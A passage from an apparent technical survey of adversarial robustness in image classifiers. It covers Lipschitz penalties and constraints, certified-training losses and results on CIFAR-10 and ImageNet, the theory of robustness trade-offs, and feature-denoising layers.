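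Most of the benefit disappeared on photographs. On CIFAR-10, penalised networks with linear final layers did better than unpenalised ones at small budgets, but the advantage shrank as the budget grew. For the prototype classifier, the average distance to an adversarial example was 0.194 with or without the penalty, well inside the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, the distance was 0.414 with the penalty and 0.387 without it, a difference within one standard deviation. Khan and colleagues concluded that the penalty had almost no benefit beyond MNIST for networks with an ordinary final layer.

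With the linear layer, the penalty also lowered clean accuracy, from 79.0% to 76.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.2% to 65.2% on Imagenette. Part of the Imagenette drop may come from the training schedule, since the penalised network learned more slowly and all networks trained for 50 epochs.

The CIFAR-10 result is poor partly because training never met the limit L. At the end of training, 95% of the sampled CIFAR-10 pairs still violated it, and features moved on average 0.081 times as far as the image, about two and a half times the chosen L. On MNIST, 25% of pairs violated the limit and the average was 0.028. Even if every sampled pair met the limit, that would prove little about robustness, because the penalty checks random directions and an attacker looks for the worst one.

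Khan and colleagues also describe a mistake in their preliminary experiments. They had included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack was meant to increase, so the attack was partly optimising a term that has no effect on the prediction. This made the network look much more robust than it was. They fixed this in their final tests, but they used only one random start for PGD and did not run AutoAttack, so even these figures may be somewhat high.

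### Two networks with equal accuracy

In such comparisons, the more robust network is often less accurate on clean images. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* by comparing two small fully connected CIFAR-10 networks that both had a clean accuracy of about 45%, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with 7,618.8.

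Newhouse and colleagues trained one network with a hard limit on the weights and another with only ordinary weight decay. To enforce the limit, their method shrinks singular values that are too large after each update and leaves small ones almost unchanged. They attacked both networks on 2,000 test images with increasing ℓ2 budgets. The constrained network, which had the lower Lipschitz bound, kept more of its accuracy at the larger budgets. On clean images it gave the correct class a lower average probability than the other network did, but that probability fell slowly as the attack grew stronger, while the other network's fell sharply.

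Newhouse and colleagues calculate both bounds with the length of every vector divided by the square root of its number of entries. With 3,072 inputs and ten scores, this makes each bound about 17.5 times (√(3072/10)) the ordinary ℓ2 bound, so the ordinary bounds are about 0.87 and 435. If both networks take pixel values between 0 and 1, certifying an image at a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.17 for the first network and 87 for the second.

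This is decent but narrow evidence that a much lower Lipschitz bound can accompany better resistance to attack at the same clean accuracy. The comparison covers only two networks, which differ in optimiser as well as weight limits, and their 45% clean accuracy is far below what convolutional networks achieve on CIFAR-10. Newhouse and colleagues do not name the attack, so it is hard to judge how demanding the test was. The true Lipschitz constants may differ by much less than the factor of 500 between the bounds, because a product bound can be very loose.

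### Losses that require a margin

A hard constraint fixes the Lipschitz constant L but does not enlarge the margin. Brau and colleagues point out that a network with L = 1, trained without regard to its margins, gives certificates that are valid but close to zero. The successful certified systems therefore also use a special loss.

The radius formula certifies an image at radius ε only when its margin M exceeds √2Lε. With L = 1, the three standard CIFAR-10 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 require margins of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The simplest suitable loss is the hinge loss, max(0, √2Lε − M). If the required margin is 0.2, an image with a margin of 0.15 is classified correctly but still has a loss of 0.05. Once its margin reaches 0.2, the loss is zero and training can concentrate on other images.

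Most systems use a variant of cross-entropy instead. One version subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score before applying softmax, which has the same effect as the addition to every wrong score in the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues. Prach and Lampert later added a temperature t, giving

$$t\cdot \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g(x)-m\,e_y}{t}\right),\,y\right),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, g(x) is the vector of scores, and e_y is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The usual offset is √2Lε. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii but costs more clean accuracy.

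Three other designs refine the idea:

- GloRo adds an artificial class whose score is √2Lε above the best rival of the predicted class. The network has certified an image at radius ε exactly when the artificial class does not win. With a required margin of 0.2 and an actual margin of 0.15, it wins by 0.05.
- EMMA adjusts the offset to each image's closest rival, so training does not have to push every wrong class equally far away.
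- BRONet, a network with orthogonal convolutions, uses a loss that puts less weight on images whose margins already exceed the target comfortably. This leaves more of the network's capacity for images that are not yet safe.

These losses use no adversarial examples, so the systems still count as defences used alone, but their robustness comes only partly from the constraint. *LipNeXt*, which trains with EMMA, reports ImageNet results for two versions of the same two-billion-parameter architecture, trained with different settings for different certification radii. The largest radius required in training was 1.5 times the test radius. The version trained for a radius of 36/255 classified 57.0% of clean images correctly, and the version trained for a radius of 1 classified 41.0%. Both have a Lipschitz bound of 1, so the 16-point difference comes from how they were trained.

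### The certified record

*LipNeXt* has the highest certified accuracy at nearly every radius in its own comparison. It is also the newest certified image classifier that Brau and colleagues discuss in their October 2026 tutorial. The next table gives its CIFAR-10 results beside those of earlier systems. Radii are in ℓ2 and accuracies are in per cent.

| System | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
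|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley transform | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| Skew orthogonal convolution | 27 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| LOT | 18 | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| Convex potential layer | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
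| LipNeXt, small | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

LOT makes its convolutions orthogonal, while AOL and SLL rescale their weights so that training brings them close to orthogonal. AOL has the best result at the largest radius, 49.0%, but the lowest clean accuracy in the table. Prach and Lampert, who added the temperature to the loss, also designed AOL.

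The large LipNeXt beats the small one on clean images and at a radius of 36/255 but scores 2.6 points lower at 108/255. The developers attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, and they added synthetic images from a diffusion model to the training set. With these images, the large network reached 88.2% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 79.2%, 68.0% and 54.9% at the three radii. A version with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8%. Its clean accuracy is close to the 95% or so of an ordinary network, but it cannot certify more than a third of the test images at 108/255 even though it classifies them correctly.

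More data helps certified training in general. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

Whether a method penalises or constrains the Lipschitz constant matters less here than the earlier results would suggest. LiResNet estimates each block's Lipschitz constant by power iteration and adds a penalty on the product of these estimates to the loss. This is Lipschitz regularisation, but its certified accuracy is close to BRONet's. With synthetic images, the entry for Lipschitz regularisation in *LipNeXt* reaches 78.1%, 67.0% and 54.2%, within half a point of BRONet's layers at every radius. A penalty can evidently support useful certificates if it acts on a computable bound for the whole network and the loss also requires a margin. Neither Parseval training nor the penalty of Khan and colleagues meets both conditions.

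On ImageNet, certified accuracy is much lower:

| System | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet, with synthetic images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
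| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

LipNeXt improves most clearly at a radius of 1, where it certifies 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. At 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies only half a percentage point more images than BRONet trained with synthetic images, despite having about 23 times as many parameters. LipNeXt did not use synthetic images on ImageNet, so it might improve further with them.

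Both radii are small for a large photograph. A 224×224 image, a common size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 pixel values. An attacker who changes all of them equally can shift each by less than a tenth of a brightness level within a radius of 36/255, and by about two-thirds of a level within a radius of 1.

Numerical errors may also make the newest certificates invalid. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format and replaces the matrix exponential with a short series, which introduces small errors. Its developers restore exact orthogonality once per pass through the training data, but Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its Lipschitz bound still depends on the precision of the whole computation. They do not report an invalid certificate for LipNeXt, though certification programs have had such errors before.

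### Comparison with adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training has also improved since the first version of the RobustBench leaderboard. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 model that Croce and colleagues listed for ℓ∞ at 8/255 had 66.56% accuracy under attack and 92.23% on clean images. The top model in a later copy of the leaderboard, reproduced in Carlini's *Initial Query*, is from 2023 and was trained with 50 million synthetic images. It has 71.07% accuracy under attack and 93.27% on clean images. Bunzel's 2026 survey reports a best accuracy under attack of 75.28%.

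These ℓ∞ figures can't be compared directly with the certified ones. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image. A network with L = 1 would then need a margin of about 2.46, roughly four times what it needs at 108/255, the largest radius in LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 tests. A certificate at 108/255 therefore doesn't establish whether an image would withstand the ℓ∞ attack.

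The leaderboard's ℓ2 models are a closer match. In Bunzel's survey, they averaged 76.36% accuracy under attack with a budget of 0.5, or 127.5/255. The best LipNeXt model had a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a slightly smaller radius, 108/255. The ℓ2 models' accuracy under attack would be at least as high at that radius, because every adversarial example within 108/255 is also within 0.5.

The 76.36% for the adversarially trained models is an upper bound on their true robust accuracy, while the 55.8% for LipNeXt is a lower bound, so the difference between them does not measure the advantage of adversarial training. Suppose that at the same radius one network has 80% accuracy under attack and another has 55% certified accuracy. The first can lead by at most 25 points in true robust accuracy, and it may lead by much less or even be behind. If an undiscovered attack would reduce the first to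 70%, and the second withstands every attack on 72% of images, the second is more robust.

The best LipNeXt's robust accuracy at 108/255 could be anywhere between its certified accuracy of 55.8% and its clean accuracy of 92.7%. Attacking the network would narrow that range, but *LipNeXt* reports only certified results. Computing certificates for the adversarially trained models would not settle the comparison either. Croce and colleagues note that certified methods often underestimate robustness significantly, especially for networks that weren't trained to be certified, so their leaderboard measures only accuracy under attack.

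A model's accuracy on RobustBench can only fall over time, because the benchmark accepts results from outside attacks and records the lowest accuracy found. For example, the top model of 2021 had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, which another evaluation reduced to 66.56%. By contrast, a valid certified accuracy can only change by rising, if someone finds a better way to bound the same network.

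## Why does Lipschitz control protect so little or cost so much accuracy?

There are four common explanations, each of which accounts for some of the results. A small Lipschitz constant L helps little without a large margin, computable bounds can be far above the true constant, a global limit restrains the network even where there are no images, and a smooth network may need many more parameters. On CIFAR-10, however, the best evidence points to a generalisation problem, in which networks can learn to be robust on their training images but remain much less robust on new ones.

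### Scale and the training loss

Since the certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to L, a penalty on L alone may achieve little. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, estimated how fast the scores of several CIFAR-10 networks change near test images. For each image, they searched within the 8/255 budget for the largest ratio of score change to pixel change. These ratios averaged 426 for an ordinary network, 29 for one trained with an input-gradient penalty and 26 for an adversarially trained one. The penalised and adversarially trained networks had similar averages, but their accuracies under ten-step PGD were 21.3% and 43.5%. The measure ignores the margin, so networks with similar values can differ in robustness.

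Scale also affects what a constrained network learns. Chiron and colleagues point out that dividing the scores by a temperature T in the training loss has the same effect as dividing L by T. Dividing the scores after training changes only the network's confidence, but dividing them during training leads to different weights. The group trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 with several fixed values of L. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained network for comparison.

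| Network | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| L = 16 | 85.5 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| L = 32 | 86.7 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary | 93.0 | 0.3 | – |
| Adversarially trained | 87.0 | 61.9 | – |

The network with L = 1 had almost 24 percentage points lower clean accuracy than the one with L = 32. It was also less robust than the network with L = 4, so reducing L from 4 to 1 gave no extra protection.

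Cross-entropy loss is a likely reason why Lipschitz control protects so little or reduces accuracy so much. Suppose the correct class scores 0.34 higher than each of the nine others, the margin that Brau and colleagues measured for a network with L = 1. Softmax then gives the correct class a probability of only 13.5%. If all scores were 32 times as large, the margin would be 10.9 and the probability 99.98%. With L = 1, even correctly classified images keep a high loss, so training continues to enlarge their margins when it could be correcting mistakes. With L = 128, certifying an image at 36/255 takes a margin of 25.6, but a margin of 10 already brings the loss close to zero, so training does little to increase it further.

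Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) showed in *Pay attention to your loss* that, with two classes and a very small L, minimising cross-entropy amounts to maximising the average margin, with mistakes counted as negative margins. This can favour an inaccurate classifier. Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line, with 60% of class A at 0 and 40% at 2, and half of class B at 1 and half at 3. A score that zigzags between 0 for A and 1 for B has a slope of at most 1 and separates the classes perfectly, and the classes' average scores differ by 1. If the score is simply the position on the line, the averages are 0.8 and 2, which differ by 1.2, but no cut-off classifies more than 80% of the inputs correctly. Béthune and colleagues proved that the error can come arbitrarily close to 50% even when the classes do not overlap.

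They partly blame the default temperature for the poor accuracy that earlier papers reported for networks with L = 1. With a better setting, a small convolutional network with L = 1 reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. For a given architecture, however, settings that raised clean accuracy still lowered robustness.

### Bounds that overstate the slope

In the table, the network with L = 128 kept 32.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5, but only 0.8% of images could be certified at less than a third of that distance. AutoAttack may have missed some adversarial examples, but a gap this large suggests that the network is much more robust than its certificates show. The certificates rely on an upper bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant, and such bounds can be loose even for very simple functions.

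Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, illustrate this with the absolute value:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

A two-layer ReLU network can compute |x|. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and after the ReLU the second layer adds the two numbers. The output never changes faster than the input, so the network's Lipschitz constant is 1. In ℓ∞, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix, which is 1 for the first layer and 2 for the second, so the product bound is 2. In ℓ2, each layer has a spectral norm of √2, and the product is again 2. If k copies of this network follow one another, they still compute |x|, but the product bound is 2^k, or 1,024 for ten copies.

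Huster and colleagues proved that no other ReLU network can do better than 2 for this function in ℓ∞. Their proof uses a quantity that they call intrinsic variability. For a function f of one variable with slope f′, it is

$$I(f') = V(f') + |f'(-\infty)| + |f'(\infty)| ,$$

where V(f′) is the total amount by which the slope changes. For |x|, the slope changes once, from −1 to 1, so I is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A straight line of slope 1 has I = 2. Applying a ReLU never increases I, and a weighted sum increases it by at most the sum of the absolute weights, which the layer's ℓ∞ norm already limits. A network with a product bound of k therefore has I of at most 2k along any line through its input space, if one unit along the line changes each input by at most 1. Since |x| has I = 4, its bound must be at least 2.

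More corners widen the gap between the product bound and the Lipschitz constant. A zigzag with ten corners and slopes of 1 and −1 has I = 22, so its product bound is at least 11, although its Lipschitz constant is still 1. Penalising the bound therefore discourages functions that bend often, even when their slopes are gentle.

Experiments in the same paper suggest that this matters in practice. Huster and colleagues trained a two-layer MNIST network with 500 hidden units and penalised the product of its two layers' norms. A moderate penalty let them certify more images at larger radii. Stronger penalties lowered clean accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates, on both training and test images. Adding layers improved results only mildly in ℓ2, and the deeper networks were hard to train in ℓ∞.

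A tighter bound treats both layers together and takes the worst combination of active and inactive ReLUs. For |x|, the possible slopes are 1, −1 and 0, so this bound is exactly 1. Training with it gave better certificates on MNIST, and the resulting network had more intrinsic variability than any network with the same product bound could have. But the bound also counts combinations of ReLUs that can never be active together, so it is still loose for some functions.

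### Activations that preserve the gradient

A different activation function removes the obstacle more directly. With the absolute value as its activation, a network computes |x| in one layer with a bound of 1. MaxMin, the version of GroupSort that sorts pairs, also works. The first layer maps x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), and MaxMin sorts it into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. The next layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is also 1.

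Sorting also preserves the length of gradients, which ReLU layers can shrink. Anil and colleagues tested how much this matters by training networks with L = 1 to reproduce cone-shaped functions with slope 1. With 512 inputs and seven layers, the ReLU network scored 0.49, MaxMin 0.88 and a version that sorts the whole layer 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit. On MNIST, where they allowed a Lipschitz constant of 10, the steepest slope they found near the training images was closer to 8 for the ReLU network and much nearer the limit for the sorting network.

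They also proved that networks with MaxMin can approximate any single-output function with L = 1 arbitrarily closely on a bounded set. The proof constrains the ℓ∞ norms of most layers, and they did not settle whether the same holds for spectral norms. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a similar result for a family of residual networks. Huster and colleagues' objection therefore applies to ReLU networks with product bounds, not to Lipschitz-constrained networks in general.

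### Limits that apply everywhere

An attacker limited to small perturbations can reach only inputs close to real images. But a global Lipschitz constant depends on the network's steepest slope over all inputs, which may occur at inputs that look like random noise. Limiting the slope there may reduce the network's flexibility without making any real image safer.

Newhouse and colleagues found an extreme gap between a language model's global Lipschitz bound and its ordinary behaviour. They trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in internet text. They modified the attention layers to have a finite bound and limited the norm of every weight matrix. With a norm limit of 1, the whole model had a bound of 10 but predicted only 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. With a limit of 16 and four times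 as much training text, the model matched the baseline's accuracy, but its bound was 10^264.

The bound grows so fast because errors compound across layers. The residual connections average each block's output with its input, which keeps the constant at 1 only if the block's own constant is at most 1. But two matrices of norm 16 can raise a block's constant above 200. The bound for attention also depends on how large its inputs can become, so an overestimate in one layer produces a larger one in the next.

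On a sample of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 in the constrained model and 148,480 in the baseline. The constrained model was evidently far from the worst case that its bound allows. But a small activation can still change quickly as the input changes, so the measurement does not show that the true Lipschitz constant is small or that the model resists attacks.

Global Lipschitz bounds can be as tight as local ones. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced GloRo, describes a robust classifier whose local Lipschitz constant equals the global one at every point. Trained GloRo networks fall short of this ideal. The steepest slopes found near individual images were 6–35% of the global bound, compared with almost 0% in ordinary networks. These figures come from a search, so the true local slopes may be higher. GloRo outperformed BCP, a method that certifies images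 with local bounds, even though GloRo's bounds were looser. Global control probably reduces accuracy somewhat, but this comparison suggests that it is not the main obstacle.

### How many parameters does a smooth fit need?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model may need far more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than to fit it at all. For n training examples with d input values each, and a model with p parameters, their law of robustness is roughly

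$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

About n parameters are usually enough to fit n training labels, but fitting them while keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded takes about nd parameters, where d is the number of values in each input. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with random labels of 1 and −1. Under a condition called isoperimetry, a function with a small L takes nearly the same value on most inputs when d is large. The chance that one fixed function fits all n random labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. One of these functions is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

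This is a lower bound on L, so it rules out smooth fits by small models but does not guarantee that large models will be smooth. The law applies only when the labels are noisy and the model fits the training data more closely than the true relationship between inputs and labels does, which requires fitting some of the noise. It does not apply if training stops before that point. Without label noise, a small, smooth and perfectly accurate model may exist.

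Bubeck and Sellke give estimates for real data that they call highly speculative. They treat the hardest part of a task as noise and replace d with a smaller effective dimension, since images do not vary freely in every pixel. This suggests one to ten million parameters for MNIST and 10 to 100 billion for ImageNet. In MNIST experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and kept rising up to three million. On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt has two billion parameters, and its certified accuracy is only about one point higher than that of the one-billion version. This is weak evidence either way because both models are below the estimated range.

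The law's lower bound depends heavily on its assumptions, as later versions show. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the isoperimetry condition. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) states that the bound is then of order n^(1/d) for arbitrary data of bounded size. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the bound places almost no restriction on the network. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) keeps isoperimetry and gives explicit constants. Its bound includes a factor of ε/512, where ε here is the amount by which the training error falls below the noise level. The law is therefore better for describing how L scales with model size than for predicting L for a particular network.

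Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robustness on new inputs. More and colleagues began to address this question. Noise makes some test error unavoidable, so a smooth model that fits its training data to below that level of error must have a gap between its robust training error and its robust test error. This links overfitting to poor robust generalisation, but it does not establish how accurate a robust classifier can be.

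### Robust and accurate classifiers can exist

Robustness and accuracy need not conflict in principle. Huster and colleagues proved that if any two images from different classes are more than a distance c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant L = 2/c classifies every image correctly under all perturbations shorter than c/2. For two classes, the function's score is 1 at each image of the first class and −1 at each image of the second, and it moves linearly to 0 over a distance of c/2 from each image.

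In CIFAR-10, 95% of images are at least 4.58 in ℓ2 distance from the nearest image of another class. That would allow a robust radius of 2.29 around each of them, about sixteen times the standard 36/255. Yang and colleagues found that the two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in ℓ∞, or 54 brightness levels. A classifier could therefore in principle withstand changes of almost 27 levels to every pixel value, compared with the usual budget of eight. MNIST, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet are also well separated once a few duplicates and very noisy images are removed.

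Yang and colleagues give a simple robust classifier for such data, which chooses the class that contains the nearest possible image. If classes are at least 2r apart, moving a cat image by less than r leaves it closer to the cats than to any other class. They conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not inherent in these image datasets.

A network limited to L = 1 can have any decision boundary that an unconstrained network can. Béthune and colleagues note that dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with L = 1 and the same predictions. They trained a network with L = 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which it could only memorise. The constraint therefore allows very complicated boundaries, but this result does not show that the margins are large. For two classes, the ideal score is the distance to the decision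 boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its slope is 1, and its certificate equals the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example.

These results prove that good classifiers exist, but not that training can find them. The nearest-class rule requires knowing every possible image of each class. Huster and colleagues' function needs only the training images, but it gives a score of 0 to any new image that is more than c/2 from every training image, so it often makes no prediction. They expected it to generalise poorly.

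### Why robustness generalises poorly

In 2018, Huster and colleagues thought that existing methods mostly underfitted, since certificates were about as weak on training images as on new ones. Newer networks can overfit instead. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained networks with L = 1 on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, without the usual random crops and flips, and with a loss that required large margins. A fully connected network could certify almost every training image at a radius of 1, about seven times the standard 36/255, but its certified accuracy on test images was much lower at every radius.

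Neither the Lipschitz constraint nor the optimiser prevented a robust fit to the 50,000 training images, though Prach and Lampert add that a larger dataset might still require larger networks. They also designed an architecture that reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one loss and 61.7% certified accuracy with another, so the architecture did not prevent ordinary generalisation either.

Adversarial training has a similar gap. In tests by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of training images correctly under PGD, but only 43.5% of test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap for several methods. For TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also discourages perturbations within the budget from changing the output, dropout raised test accuracy under PGD from 48.6% to 52.3%.

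Prach and Lampert attribute the poor generalisation to the features that a robust network can use. They split CIFAR-10 images into principal components, directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 components left about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on what remained still reached about 85% test accuracy. Images differ so little along the remaining directions that a small perturbation can erase the information there, so a robust network cannot rely on it.

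The 16 strongest components, by contrast, contain about 72% of the variance, and a network with L = 1 could use them to certify 97% of the training images. But even an ordinary network trained on them reached only 43% test accuracy. When Prach and Lampert combined these 16 components with the weak ones, leaving out those in between, ordinary accuracy was 86% and robust accuracy was 35%.

They also constructed a mathematical example in which this difference is extreme. Each input has many features that are randomly 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination. One further feature is tiny, but its sign always gives the correct label. An ordinary classifier can use this feature to be right every time. Because an attacker can erase it, a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary rule, and it can do no better than chance on combinations it has never seen.

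For 50,000 training examples, their construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, so average robust accuracy is below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists. This proves that robust learning can require vastly more data than ordinary learning. It doesn't prove that this happens for photographs, because images are far more regular than an arbitrary rule.

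On real images, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert kept total computation equal in this comparison and found that extra computation alone helped much less. If the gain per doubling stayed the same, going from 62% to 92% would take six doublings, or 3.2 million images. The true number is probably higher, because the gains shrink as certified accuracy approaches 100%.

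## How do feature denoising layers work?

Feature denoising filters the activations between a network's layers, rather than limiting how fast the network's scores can change. Xie, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) after comparing the feature maps of clean and attacked photographs.

### Noise in the feature maps

In one example from Xie and colleagues, PGD changed each pixel value in a photograph of a digital clock by at most 16 brightness levels, and an ordinary 50-layer residual network then classified the clock as a space heater. This was a strong attack, since RobustBench's ImageNet budget allows only about four levels. A channel from the middle of the network was active mainly on the informative parts of the clean photograph, but on the attacked one it was also strongly active in regions irrelevant to the clock. Xie and colleagues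 show several more pairs with this pattern and argue that the false activations can overwhelm the real ones and so change the prediction.

A perturbation budget limits the change to the pixels but not the change to the features. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured the change at each layer l as

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x')-f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|},$$

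where $f_l(x)$ is the layer's output for the clean image and $f_l(x')$ its output for the changed one. Averaged over 30 attacked ImageNet photographs, the change near the output was much larger than the change that random noise caused there.

The growth may be less gradual than this suggests. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, compared consecutive layers in 12 combinations of dataset and network. They used harmless image changes to set a normal limit on growth for each step between layers. At least one step exceeded its limit for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly changed ones. On average, the largest growth factor made up 70% of the sum of the factors for all the steps. In a network with nine steps, for example, one step might multiply the squared change by 19 while the other eight left it the same.

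Both measurements compare two images in the same network. Showing that a denoising layer reduces noise would require comparing networks with and without it, which Xie and colleagues admit is difficult. Adding the layer and retraining tends to change the size and distribution of all the features, so a smaller difference between clean and attacked features may only mean that the features are smaller. Liao and colleagues divide the difference by the size of the features, which corrects for scale but still counts changes that later layers ignore. The evidence that feature noise causes misclassification therefore consists largely of pictures.

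### The denoising block

A denoising block has three parts. A filter, the denoising operation, smooths the incoming feature maps. A 1×1 convolution then recombines the filtered channels, and the block adds the result to its original input. If $x_i$ is the vector of all channels' activations at position i, and $y_i$ is the filtered vector, the output is

$$z_i = x_i + W y_i .$$

The matrix W contains the weights of the 1×1 convolution, which mixes channels at each position without combining neighbouring positions, so only the filter smooths the features. The filter can remove real information along with noise, so the layer adds its input back to preserve that information. During training, the network learns through W how much weight to give the filtered features. Both the convolution and the added input matter for robustness in practice.

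Facebook's released code for these networks, copied in *Feature Space Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020), adds batch normalisation after the convolution and initialises its scale to zero. Each block therefore initially returns its input unchanged, and the filter gradually takes effect during training. Xie and colleagues train the blocks together with the rest of the network on adversarial examples.

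### Mean and median filters

The simplest filters look only at a small neighbourhood Ω(i) around each position, such as a 3×3 square. The mean filter averages it:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{|\Omega(i)|}\sum_{j\in\Omega(i)} x_j .$$

The median filter takes the middle value, separately for each channel:

$$y_i = \operatorname{median}\{x_j : j\in\Omega(i)\}.$$

Suppose one channel has a row of five activations, all zero except for a false 3 in the centre. The table shows how filters three positions wide change this row.

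| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean spreads the 3 into three 1s, which lowers the peak but leaves the total unchanged. The median removes it, because every group of three neighbours contains at least two zeros. Median filters also keep edges sharp. At the boundary between a region of 0s and a region of 3s, the mean produces a 1 and a 2, while the median leaves the step as it was. But a median would also delete a real activation only one position wide.

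The false 3 is still present in the block's output. With the median filter, $y_i$ is zero everywhere in this row, so the block adds nothing. In a wide region of real 3s, the median is also 3, so the block outputs 6 if W multiplies this channel by 1. A later layer could subtract 3 and apply a ReLU, which would leave the real activations at 3 and reduce the false one to 0. With the mean filter, the false activation would become 4 and the real ones 6. The block thus makes it easier for later layers to separate isolated activations from widespread ones, but doesn't itself remove the isolated ones.

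Xie and colleagues show feature maps just before the filter and just after it, when much of the noise has disappeared, but not after the block has added its input back. Their pictures therefore don't show how much noise remains in the block's output. The network in these pictures was also adversarially trained, unlike the one in which they first observed the noise.

### Filters that weight by similarity

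A plain mean blurs edges because it gives every neighbour the same weight. The bilateral filter gives more weight to neighbours whose features are similar to those at the current position:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j\in\Omega(i)} f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j .$$

Here f measures similarity and C(x) is a normalising factor. Non-local means uses the same formula, but the sum runs over the set $\mathcal L$ of all positions in the feature map:

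$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j\in\mathcal L} f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j .$$

If an image shows a brick wall, the filter can average the features of one brick with those of similar bricks on the far side of the image. Both filters come from classical image processing, where similarity usually depends on the distance between pixel values or patches. Neural networks more often use dot products, which are easier to compute with standard software (Wang, Girshick and colleagues, *Non-local Neural Networks*, 2017). Xie and colleagues test two versions of the similarity function f, which apply to both filters.

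The softmax version, also called Gaussian, is

$$f(x_i,x_j)=e^{\theta(x_i)^\top\phi(x_j)/\sqrt d},\qquad C(x)=\sum_{j} f(x_i,x_j),$$

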